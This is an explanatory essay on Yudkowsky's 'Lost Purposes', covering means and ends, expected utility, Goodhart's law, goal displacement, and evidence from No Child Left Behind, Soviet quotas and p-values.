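# Yudkowsky's "Lost Purposes": when means outlive their ends

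## What the essay argues

*Lost Purposes* (2007) is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence. A lost purpose, in his sense, is a means that people keep pursuing after it has stopped serving its original end. Yudkowsky thinks this rarely happens when one person carries out their own plan, but happens all the time in large organizations. His examples are students cramming for exams they intend to forget, schools drilling for mandatory tests, Soviet factories filling their quotas with tiny shoes, and medical researchers who aim at a p-value.

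Yudkowsky published the essay on 25 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers. It belongs to the Sequences, several hundred posts he wrote between 2006 and 2009 (MIRI, 2015). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he was a senior researcher. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and moved his posts there. An edited selection came out in 2015 as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which arranges 333 essays in 26 lettered sequences. *Lost Purposes* is the last of ten essays in Part M, *Fragile Purposes*, which is mostly about minds and goal-directed systems in general. It assumes theory explained in two of the other essays, and its argument is hard to judge without them.

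Yudkowsky opens with a memory from kindergarten or first grade, when an adult asked him to pray and gave him a transliterated Hebrew prayer. He asked what the words meant and was told he didn't need to know, since as long as he prayed in Hebrew "it would work anyway". He says this reply began his break with Judaism.

In the comments under *Lost Purposes*, one reader agreed that it was stupid to tell a child that the meaning of a recitation makes no difference. The reader thought a similar practice was more defensible, telling the child that they need not know the meaning *now*. That child recites in order to understand some years later, while a child told that the meaning makes no difference is given no purpose beyond reciting.

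### Means and ends

People want some things for their own sake and others because they expect them to lead to something else they want. Yudkowsky calls these terminal and instrumental values. Philosophers have an old, similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any value that is not intrinsic. Yudkowsky's terms describe what an agent wants and leave open what is really good.

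Yudkowsky introduces the distinction between terminal and instrumental values in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), which he posted earlier the same month. In his example, his sister has flesh-eating pneumonia. He wants her to live and he wants to give her penicillin. English uses "want" for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. As a first attempt, he defines an instrumental value as something desirable strictly because of its expected consequences, and a terminal value as something desirable without that condition.

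He then finds a hole in his own definition. If saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he wouldn't save her, and yet it would be odd to conclude that her life was only ever a means to the absence of black holes. So he gives up on English and builds a toy decision system out of four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

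EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. The agent picks the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility in the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The black hole is no longer a puzzle, because "sister recovers, Earth disappears" is a separate outcome with its own very low utility.

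Yudkowsky distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. Both are real numbers, but he treats confusing them as a type error, like confusing wind speed with temperature. He imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother cares only about her own state of mind. When presented with a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she attached more importance to that decision. This reply shifts from which outcomes she wanted to how she ranked her actions. Every choice involves ranking actions, so the reply doesn't show that she was selfish.

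This system has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate step for an agent to want. Instrumental values become useful only when someone has to compute a plan. A plan is a sequence of acts, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, there are already a million plans. A planner who notices that some state B usually leads to a wanted state C, however one gets to B, can treat B as worth having and look for an act that leads to it, which saves most of the work. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and says an agent should drop it wherever the regularity fails. For example, getting into the car is usually a good step toward the shops, but not if it takes tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

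### The trip for chocolate

The supermarket example, which runs through several of these essays, illustrates the shortcut. You want chocolate, and you can drive to a supermarket that has it. To drive there, you need your keys to open the car door and get in, so you put them in your pocket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and you take the keys out again.

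Yudkowsky gives no figures, so these are only illustrative. If the chocolate is worth 10 and the trip's inconvenience takes away 2, going out is worth 8 when the shop has chocolate and −2 when it doesn't. With a 0.9 chance of stock, setting out is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, against 0 for staying at home. After the news, the chance of stock is zero and the same trip is worth −2. Opening the car door and pocketing the keys both lose their point at that moment. You don't have to cancel each step separately, because no step had a value of its own in the utility function. Some bad news would still leave the trip worthwhile, since with these numbers the chance of stock only has to be above one in five.

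Now suppose that somebody earns 1 for each car door they open, because doors are easy to count. Opening the door is worth the same to them whether the shop is full or in ruins. They may have heard on the radio that the shop is in ruins, but that doesn't affect their calculation. This is how Yudkowsky pictures an organization, and it explains his remark that organizations do things that would "mark literal insanity" in a single mind, even though each person involved can be sane and nobody has to forget anything.

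*Leaky Generalizations* (2007), posted three days before the essay, explains why one can't simply pay for door-openings only when they are useful. Yudkowsky describes a million dollars in a locked box, and a dozen keys connected to a machine. Several sequences of key-presses open the box, and a sufficiently wrong one burns the money. The right sequences have a short description ("the ones that open the box"), but applying it requires knowing the machine. A giant table listing the result of every sequence would mention only the keys, but no rule is both short and only about the keys. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental values often have no specification that is "both compact and local". A pay scale or a regulation has to be fairly short and refer to things that people can check on the spot, so it will usually leak, meaning that it will hold in most cases and fail in some.

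### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, and in *Lost Purposes* they lie scattered among the examples. Put in order, they come to this:

1. A means has no value apart from its end.
2. A single mind can keep track of this across many steps.
3. An organization can reward only what it can measure today.
4. Each link between an act and its consequence loses some information and some incentive.
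5. So long chains of people and institutions lose their purposes.

By definition, a means has no value apart from its end. Yudkowsky writes that "There is no expected utility without utility", because if every U(o) is zero, every EU(a) is zero too. He also calls subgoals "epiphenomena of conditional probability functions", meaning by-products of beliefs about what leads to what. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would lose its instrumental value, even though what you ultimately wanted hadn't changed. This account defines what would count as a mistake, but doesn't describe how people actually behave.

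The rest of the argument is empirical, and the evidence is uneven. Yudkowsky supports the claim about single minds with his own observation: "I rarely notice people losing track of plans they devised themselves." He thinks one person can follow the chances through a dozen intermediate events. This is an impression, open to doubt, and it covers only plans that people devised themselves.

Yudkowsky claims that organizations can reward today only what someone can measure and write into a contract today, which means rewarding intermediate events. Taken literally, this is too strong. A commenter on *Lost Purposes* suggested tying pensions to later outcomes, so that a teacher's pension would depend on former pupils' earnings, but acknowledged that many people deserve some of the credit. An organization can therefore wait before rewarding people, but it still has to measure something, and earnings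 are an intermediate measure if the goal was for pupils to understand the world. Another commenter argued that companies have a built-in check, since a firm that strays from making money soon sees its profits fall, but conceded that the problem persists to some extent inside the firm. The argument needs only a weaker premise, which survives these objections. More distant consequences are harder to measure and to credit to anyone in particular, so rewards tend to go to nearer ones.

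The conclusion depends on the claim about links, but Yudkowsky gives no rate of loss. If, again only for illustration, each handover preserved the purpose nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance of it surviving twelve links would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. The claim is plausible because modest losses compound. But this calculation assumes that nobody along the way repairs the damage, and real institutions have inspectors, customers who stop buying, and employees who care about the result. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that people "do often want to do their jobs, all else being equal".

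He also treats as one problem two kinds of loss that need different remedies. A door-opener who never hears about the earthquake lacks information, and a telephone call would help. If they have heard but carry on because they are paid to open doors, they lack an incentive to stop, and telling them again won't help.

The premises therefore imply that longer chains tend to lose more purpose unless something restores it. Yudkowsky puts this more grandly, writing that the worst "metathreat" to a complex civilization is its own complexity. Yet he is also amazed that anything at all remains of the original purpose of schooling, which means some of it does. The essay does not explain what preserves it.

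### The remedy

One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was proposing anything, since large organizations seem worth having despite their waste. Yudkowsky proposes very little for organizations beyond a quip about sending the politicians to school. His remedy is a habit for individuals, which he illustrates with an image from swordsmanship.

The source is Miyamoto Musashi's *A Book of Five Rings*, which the Japanese swordsman dated 1645. Musashi writes that whenever you parry, hit, spring, strike or touch the enemy's sword, "you must cut the enemy in the same movement". A fighter who thinks only of the parry will not manage the cut. The passage comes from a teaching called "Attitude No-Attitude", where an attitude is a way of holding the long sword. Musashi recognizes five attitudes and says that their one purpose is to cut the enemy. He also says that attitudes are not needed, yet exist. This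 apparent contradiction is very close to what Yudkowsky says about instrumental values, which are absent from the basic account of a decision but reappear as useful regularities on the way to an end. Musashi also includes the warning about leaks, since he wants the fighter to change attitudes as the situation demands and calls fixed formation bad.

A commenter who practises medieval fighting arts objected that a swordsman's first aim is to stay alive, that parrying without cutting is sometimes the right move, and that the goal is sometimes to disarm a man and take him prisoner. Another commenter defended Musashi by saying that his duels were to the death, and that a fighter with two goals hesitates and dies. The objection applies to Musashi's image of the swordsman, which suits an agent with exactly one terminal value. It doesn't apply to the essay's principle, because a parry that saves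 your life also serves an end.

Yudkowsky then asks why any individual would lose track of the purpose of a swordfight, and answers that someone else taught them to fight. A fighter who learned the moves without the reasons won't know when the usual method fails. The same goes for the child with the prayer. This qualifies what he said earlier about single minds. A mind that keeps track of its purposes when it makes its own plan can still lose them, even without a bureaucracy, when it inherits a plan from others. Nobody can reinvent every art from scratch (the same medieval fencer compared it to generating physics from within yourself), so in practice the advice must be to recover the reason behind each rule you adopt.

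Yudkowsky uses the phrase "looking to the generator" for asking what made something seem like a good idea. He compares people who don't do this, including those who dream up wishes for an imagined AI, to players who know that the ball bounced but don't look back to see where from. The line "It has only your intention," from C. J. Cherryh's novel *The Paladin*, makes the same point about swords.

The habit is supposed to cover beliefs as well as actions. In epistemic rationality, the art of forming true beliefs, each rule should cut through to the truth as each parry cuts through to the enemy. Yudkowsky's *Purpose and Pragmatism* (2007), posted the next day, develops this idea with the example of two people arguing over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound. If they needed to know whether the falling tree would set off landmines, agreeing on the meaning of "sound" would not affect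 the mines, so anyone still arguing over the word has lost track of what they needed to know.

Yudkowsky denies that truth amounts to usefulness. He calls that idea a lost purpose in its own right, "a mistaking of the indicator for the indicated", and a "subgoal stomp", a term he had used in 2001 for a subgoal that overrides or replaces the goal it was meant to serve. Usefulness in prediction is among the best signs that a belief is true, but he compares equating the two to saying that driving to the supermarket *is* eating chocolate.

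The parallel is that in both cases Y follows from X with a probability just below 1. Driving to the shop almost always gets you chocolate, and a "Chocolate for sale" sign almost always means the shop has some. Someone who rounds the probability up to 1 will keep driving to an empty shop, or keep insisting that the sign is up even as another customer says the shelves are bare. Yudkowsky adds that the two arts must still differ, since one is about getting what you want and the other about finding out what is true.

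Yudkowsky ends *Lost Purposes* by saying that an exceptionally strong abhorrence of lost purposes has driven his life, and that he hopes it can become "a learnable skill". The essay contains no exercise for learning it, but the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, later taught one that comes close, called goal factoring. You list the goals that something you do is supposed to serve, then check whether it still serves them. *Training Regime Day 7: Goal Factoring*, a lesson on LessWrong, gives a reason for doing this that resembles Yudkowsky's argument: an action usually has a clear connection to a goal when you first take it up, but you tend to keep doing it even if the connection shifts. The Center's own text, *Goal Factoring*, labels the evidence for the technique "Anecdotally strong" and says that it does not derive from any particular body of psychological research.

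## How lost purposes differ from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, to stop tracking the goal once the proxy becomes a target. Lost purposes and Goodhart's law overlap, but each can occur without the other. Readers often treat them as the same idea, though *Lost Purposes* never mentions Goodhart's law. The stock illustration of the law on LessWrong is a Soviet factory that makes masses of tiny, useless nails when its target is the number of nails, and a few giant ones when its target is their total weight. This example closely resembles Yudkowsky's shoe factory.

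### What Goodhart's law says

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He had monetary policy in mind. Davies explains in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the money supply had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, which policymakers cared about. When they targeted the money supply to steer prices and activity, the relation broke down.

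Most people know Goodhart's law from a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Davies thinks this is too broad. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's problem arises when the target is only related to what you care about.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the relation between proxy and goal can collapse:

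- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise.
- Extremal: very high proxy values lie in a region where the usual relation no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy.

They consider the first unavoidable, since no proxy is exact. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus an error ξ:

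M = G + ξ

Suppose a test score is the sum of the ability the test is supposed to measure and an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If someone scores 6 points above average, then on average 3 of those points come from ability and 3 from luck. The top scorer is still the best choice, because a higher score predicts higher ability.

How badly selecting on a proxy fails depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. Power-law errors, which are very large far more often, are worse. If the goal has a maximum value, its average among the people selected first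 rises and then falls as the cutoff goes up, until selection is no better than chance. At that point nearly everyone above the cutoff is there because of a huge error, and such errors are as common among poor candidates as among good ones.

Among those selected, the correlation between score and true value can even turn negative. A worse candidate needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and when errors follow a power law, candidates who needed a larger error also tend to exceed the cutoff by more. If the error's density falls off as x⁻⁴, the expected excess is half the error needed. With a cutoff of 10, a candidate whose true value is 0 needs an error of at least 10 and, if selected, scores 15 on average, while one whose true value is 1 needs an error of at least 9 and scores 14.5 on average.

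All this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which harder selection makes the goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out two more cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the first, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. Selection then keeps improving the goal, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy fades to zero. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. So selecting on a proxy can be harmless, useless or ruinous, and you can't predict which from a good correlation beforehand.

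### A school with ten hours

In an invented example, a school has 10 hours to fill. An hour of drill adds 3 to the test score and 1 to learning, while an hour of broad teaching adds 1 to the score and 3 to learning. Splitting the hours evenly gives 20 for both the score and learning. Spending all 10 hours on drill gives a score of 30 and learning of 10.

As long as nobody rewards the score, it can be an excellent proxy for learning. Suppose every school splits its time evenly, but some have 8 hours and others have 12. The schools with 8 hours get 16 for both score and learning, and those with 12 get 24 for both, so the score tracks learning exactly. In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, budgets come to depend on the score, and schools change how they split their time. Among schools with the same number of hours, those with the highest scores are then the ones where children learn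 least.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether anyone has lost a purpose. Suppose the head of the school switched to drill, honestly believing it was good for learning, and then sees evidence that it isn't. The numbers up to this point are the same whatever the head does next. If the head goes back to the even split, the children have lost some learning to Goodhart's law, but the school was aiming at learning all along. If the head believes the evidence but carries on with drill because those 10 extra points secure the budget, drill has become a lost purpose.

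Goodhart's law concerns how well a proxy tracks a goal once people optimize for the proxy, while a lost purpose concerns whether people can find out that a means no longer serves its end, and what they do if they find out.

Goodhart's law can apply without a lost purpose, as when an employer in good faith hires the top scorer on an aptitude test. The new hire will probably be somewhat worse than the score suggests. The employer may know this and allow for it, and would drop the test if they learned that it predicted nothing.

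Goodhart's law doesn't explain the prayer in Yudkowsky's opening story. Nobody used the prayer as a measure or was under pressure to recite more of it, so there was no correlation to collapse. The child learned the prayer without learning its purpose. Similarly, a family that keeps heating a house after moving out has a thermostat that works perfectly but no need for the heat.

### Merton's goal displacement

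Sociologists had described something closer to a lost purpose long before. Robert Merton, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), wrote of a "displacement of goals" in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", the same terms Yudkowsky uses. Merton argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it trains them in devotion to the rules. Their devotion then becomes stronger than the reasons for the rules justify, and they apply the rules in cases that the people who wrote them never foresaw.

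His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor held that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the country.

Merton's official has come to care about the rule itself, while the door-opener in Yudkowsky's essay opens car doors only for the pay. So goal displacement is only one way to lose a purpose. It is probably harder to reverse than the door-opener's case, because changing how an official is paid won't undo a respect for the rule learned over twenty years.

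### Forgotten, never passed on, or not paid for

The door-opener may know the end well, but nobody pays them to pursue it. Yudkowsky conflates this with two other situations. People may have known the end and forgotten it, in which case a reminder might be enough. Or they may never have learned it because whoever taught them the means left it out, in which case somebody has to explain it.

| Example in the essay | What became of the end | Is there a proxy under pressure? |
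| --- | --- | --- |
| Child reciting a Hebrew prayer | Never passed on | No |
| Fighter who learned the moves without the reasons | Never passed on | No |
| Student cramming for a required course | Known, not paid for | Yes, the exam |
| School drilling for mandatory tests | Known, not paid for | Yes, the test score |
| Publisher cramming subjects into a textbook | Known, not paid for | Yes, the number of subjects |
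| Factory making tiny shoes | Known, not paid for | Yes, the quota |
| Medical researcher aiming at p<0.05 | Known, not paid for | Yes, the p-value |

None of these examples is a clear case of forgetting, which is odd for an essay about losing track of purposes. Readers connect the essay to Goodhart's law because every example that depends on pay involves a proxy under pressure, though the other two do not. Most of what Yudkowsky says about organizations describes the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but his remarks on prayer and swordsmanship describe something else.

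The people in the bottom five rows have also kept track of their own purposes. The student wants the degree to get a job, and would drop the course on 12th-century knitting patterns as soon as the university stopped requiring it. The factory manager would make bigger shoes if the plan rewarded them. The lost purpose belongs to the arrangement as a whole, and may not be the purpose of anyone in it.

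Yudkowsky blames textbooks that cover too much on purchasing committees, which compare books by how many subjects they cover and don't coordinate between grades. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, also complained that publishers crammed in large amounts of material, according to National Academies Press' *The Challenges Facing California*. But he blamed the states, since each wrote its own science standards and publishers tried to satisfy several at once.

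### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8. Schools that took federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe sanctions, up to replacing staff.

Yudkowsky cites "a recent study here in the Bay Area" without a reference. It was a survey of 923 elementary teachers by the research organization WestEd and the Lawrence Hall of Science, a center at the University of California, Berkeley. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Science courses nearly extinct in elementary grades, study finds* (2007) reported it a month before the essay appeared. His figures are right, but they overlap. The 80% includes the 16% of teachers who spent no time on science, along with the 64% who spent up to an hour a week. The other 20% spent more.

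The survey also gives some support to his explanation. Most of the teachers who taught no science worked at schools that had missed the Act's benchmarks and were trying to catch up. One fourth-grade teacher told the Chronicle that the Act's demands had made it "almost impossible to devote enough time to science". This teacher seems to have known the purpose of the work but felt unable to serve it.

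Science teaching in California had other problems, though. In the same survey, 41% of teachers felt unprepared to teach science, against 4% for mathematics. Dennis Bartels, who directed a science museum in San Francisco, pointed to a series of state budget crises and said that by 2007 the state had about a third of the support money for science it had seven years earlier. We also lack a proper before-and-after comparison. Education Week's *The Status of Science Education in Bay Area Elementary Schools* (2007) compares its results with an average of 125 minutes a week from 2002, which comes from a separate study by another firm. A later statewide survey, in WestEd's *High Hopes, Few Opportunities*, found that 40% of elementary teachers taught science for an hour or less a week in 2010 and 2011. That is half the Bay Area figure, though it covers a different population.

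The shift was smaller nationally, and most school districts did not report cutting science. In the survey behind the Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools*, 58% of districts said they had increased time for English since the Act took effect, by an average of 141 minutes a week. Some 28% said they had cut science, by an average of 75 minutes, and 36% said they had cut social studies by about as much.

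These are officials' recollections of what changed, and they can't isolate the effect of the Act, which is hard to do because it reached every state at once. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, compared states that already had similar systems with states where such pressure was new, since any effect of the Act should be largest in the second group. They found that the Act moved about 45 minutes a week out of science and social studies and into reading and mathematics, mostly reading. Their estimate for science works out to a loss of about 22 minutes a week, from around 160, and is only weakly significant. They call the effects on time "fairly modest".

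Yudkowsky's claim that schools now spent "virtually all classroom time" preparing for mandated tests is greatly exaggerated. In a national survey from 2001, before the No Child Left Behind Act, 36% of elementary teachers in states with high-stakes tests reported more than 30 hours of test preparation a year, against 12% where the stakes were low. Thirty hours is less than a week and a half of teaching in the core subjects. This count would miss drill done within ordinary lessons, but it is still far below "virtually all". Yudkowsky also mentions a school where taking the tests supposedly used up 40% of classroom time, but says he couldn't find the source.

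*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) examined whether children learned more under the Act or just got better at their state's exam. It used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no stakes for schools. These scores would have had little reason to change if schools had only been drilling for the state exam. By 2007 the Act had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap between black and white pupils in 2000. Reading scores didn't improve, even though most of the extra teaching time went to reading.

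Jacob's earlier study of Chicago's public schools offers evidence of Goodhart's law as well. Scores rose after the city introduced test-based accountability, but younger pupils made no similar gains on a separate low-stakes state exam. For science, the subject Yudkowsky worried about, the best evidence is mildly reassuring. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz compared very similar schools whose risk of failing differed because their states had different rules. They found that the pressure had positive or neutral effects on achievement in reading, mathematics and science.

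My reading of all this would put the Act well short of the collapse that Yudkowsky describes.

 

Pressure from testing under the No Child Left Behind Act distorted what schools taught, but it also helped some children learn mathematics. The distortion came from the choice of what to test. Davies argues that people who complain of "teaching to the test" are really describing a failure to test for the outcomes they want. From the 2007–08 school year, the Act also required states to test science, but Education Week (2007) reported that they could choose whether to count the scores. News of the problem did reach Congress, which replaced the Act after thirteen years, in 2015, with a law that kept the annual tests and left most of the consequences to the states.

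### Soviet quotas

Yudkowsky gives no source for either of his shoe factories. The story of the tiny shoes circulates as an anecdote, much like that of the giant nail, which a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* made famous. Neither story is good evidence that a real factory did what it describes.

But the behavior behind the jokes is well documented. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan counted their output in tons. In *Forging Success* (2011), the economic historian Mark Harrison used archival records to study managers who falsified their production figures between 1943 and 1962. Such cases commonly involved conspiracies, and the authorities often treated the offenders leniently. This fits Yudkowsky's second factory, which reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes,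 and his remark that the superiors had their own reasons not to look too hard.

The two factories cheat in different ways. One makes tiny shoes, which do meet a quota that counts pairs, so a better quota might help. The other files a false report, which it could do under any quota. The remedy for that is an inspector who gains nothing from believing the report.

### The p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Yudkowsky writes that, according to several sources, most published medical findings with p<0.05 are untrue. John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the best-known source, derives the claim from a model.

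Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At the 5% significance threshold, about 45 of the 900 false ones will pass by chance. If the studies are large enough to detect 80% of real effects, they also yield 80 true findings, and 36% of the positive results are false. If the studies are small and detect only 20% of real effects, they yield only 20 true findings, and most of the positive results are false. Ioannidis also includes bias, which raises the share of false results further.

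Researchers dispute whether medicine looks like this. Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek (2014) collected p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals and estimated that about 14% of the positive findings were false. Ioannidis replied that the p-values authors choose for their abstracts are a poor sample. The essay's claim of an "actual majority" may hold for small exploratory studies, but it is doubtful for large trials in the best journals.

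Yudkowsky's point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact share. A larger study costs more, but a false hypothesis has the same 5% chance of passing whatever the study's size. A researcher who wants papers therefore has reason to spend the money on several small studies, since each is another chance at a publishable result. Some journals now accept studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results, which removes the reward for a low p-value.

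## Whether losing a purpose is always a mistake

Yudkowsky writes as though a lost purpose were always a failure. To agree with him about a particular case, you have to know what the purpose was and think it worth recovering. Several of his readers doubted one or the other. There is also evidence that individuals lose track of their ends more easily than he supposed, and that clinging to a means can be sensible.

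### Sorting instead of teaching

Robin Hanson commented under *Lost Purposes* that an organization which seems to have lost its purpose may have had a different one all along. He suggested that schools may exist to sort students by ability. This baffled the commenter Tiiba, who pointed out that most principals want all their students to go to top universities. Hanson explained that by "purpose" he meant social function, not conscious intention, and that he was talking about private schools as well as public ones.

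On this view, the course on 12th-century knitting patterns makes some sense. Employers don't need anyone to know the patterns, but they may want to know who can get through the course.

Another commenter replied that sorting could surely be done "without wasting entire years of children's lives". Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) offers an answer. Spence imagined two kinds of worker, who produce 1 and 2 and whom employers can't tell apart. Schooling teaches them nothing, and the effort of completing an amount *y* of it is as bad as losing *y* in wages for the weaker worker and *y*/2 for the abler one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everybody else. Qualifying raises a worker's wage by 1, so the weaker worker won't do it if *y\** is above 1, but the abler worker will as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts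 the two perfectly, which it couldn't do if schooling were no burden.

So sorting may require some wasted time. But in Spence's model, a requirement of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1, and nothing lowers the requirement to the minimum, so even a school system that existed only to sort could waste years by its own standard.

The sorting story also fits universities much better than the elementary schools in Yudkowsky's example, since employers don't ask how applicants did in elementary school science. Other commenters proposed that the most obvious purpose of elementary schools is to look after children during the day. One of them granted that this was consistent with years in which not much happened, but added that parents do want their children to learn, and that you can't judge textbook writers' work by how well it keeps children in the building. A school can therefore lose one of its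 purposes while still serving others.

Tests can have unadvertised uses too. One commenter's parents were administrators in a tough urban district, and they valued the No Child Left Behind tests even though they already knew which schools and employees were failing. The scores gave them something objective to blame for decisions that had been politically impossible before.

People can use Hanson's argument to excuse anything. Taken literally, the management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" implies that a factory that makes tiny shoes has the purpose of making tiny shoes, and that no purpose can ever be lost. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the slogan's acronym) accepts the milder claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, you should consider that it may be succeeding at a hidden one.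 Alexander objects to treating this as the only possible explanation.

Showing that a practice has a hidden purpose requires evidence that somebody keeps it going *because* of that purpose. There is some such evidence for sorting at universities. Economists have often found that the final year of a degree raises pay by more than the earlier years do, which is odd if employers are paying only for knowledge. Yudkowsky also describes textbooks so crammed that teachers don't get through even a quarter of one in a year, and nobody in the thread proposed a hidden function for those.

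### Waste that pays for itself

The commenter who asked whether Yudkowsky was proposing anything also made a proposal, based on programming. The first version of a program always contains many bugs, which the commenter regards as lost purposes. Programmers test the program and fix the bugs they find, but never remove them all. Writing programs is still worthwhile because computers are so much faster than people. The commenter thinks we should treat organizations and laws the same way, creating only those that leave us much better off even with their waste, and then continuing to test and revise them.

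This argument can hold even when most effort is wasted. In the earlier illustration, a chain with twelve links keeps its purpose about 28% of the time. If we treat that 28% as the share of effort that still does some good, an organization does more good than the same people working alone once its size makes each of them more than about 3.5 times as productive. Workers in a modern shoe factory easily exceed that threshold compared with a cobbler.

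This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish large organizations, but Yudkowsky doesn't want to. It is weaker as a reason not to worry, because the commenter admitted that an education system is much harder to test than a program, and Yudkowsky's complaint is mostly about cases like that, where the results arrive fifteen years later. Adding up harms and benefits also doesn't show who is harmed. In his account, bad schooling harms the children, who can't vote or sit on the committees.

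Profit was supposed to be the missing test, at least for companies. Another commenter added that state organizations almost never close, even after gross failure, while an unprofitable firm is sold or goes bust. Someone replied that the state bails out a firm if it is essential enough.

A deeper problem is that profit keeps a company true to its owners' purpose, which other people may not share. One commenter recommended trying a free-to-play mobile game to experience a well-built incentive structure, with clear objectives, daily tasks and random rewards, but warned that the result is "not that different from a casino". The company behind such a game hasn't lost its purpose, and its need for profit protects players only to the extent that they can judge what the game is worth and go elsewhere.

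A commenter who blamed lost purposes on a lack of competition wanted to introduce it within the state. Two agencies could issue driving licences, with funding in proportion to the number each issued. This would give both a reason to set easy tests, as the commenter partly recognised, though insurers might give a discount to drivers who had passed the harder one. The commenter's idea for prisons is better. The authorities would assign prisoners at random to a harsh or a gentle regime, and an audit agency would find out how they were earning their living five years after release. This measures something close to what we want from prisons, and the random assignment shows how the regime affects it. However, the results would take more than five years, which is longer than many politicians can wait.

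### One mind is enough

The second premise of Yudkowsky's argument was that a single mind can keep track of its purposes. John Stuart Mill had described a counterexample that requires no bureaucracy in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. Yet many come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades.

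Mill didn't regard this as an error. He thought money had become part of such a person's happiness, as music or health can be, and he disapproved only where the desire did more harm than good to happiness in general. In Yudkowsky's terms, money has entered the utility function, and someone who really wants it for its own sake makes no mistake in piling it up. It would be a mistake to pile it up while still wanting only what it buys. It should be possible to tell the two cases apart by asking people what the money is for and seeing whether that reminder makes them stop.

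Psychologists have come close to running this test. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied the effect of a medium, a token such as points or money that has no value of its own but can be traded for something people want. In one experiment, students could work for six minutes and get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or work for seven and get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Another group had the same choice but earned points to trade for the ice cream. Six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100, and the students knew that 50 to 99 points would buy vanilla and 100 would buy pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task, which earned more points but led to the same ice cream as before.

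Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they found two other illusions. Points can make an uncertain reward feel certain, since the points are sure to arrive. They can also accumulate at a steady rate while the reward they buy grows more slowly, so that extra effort looks more worthwhile than it is.

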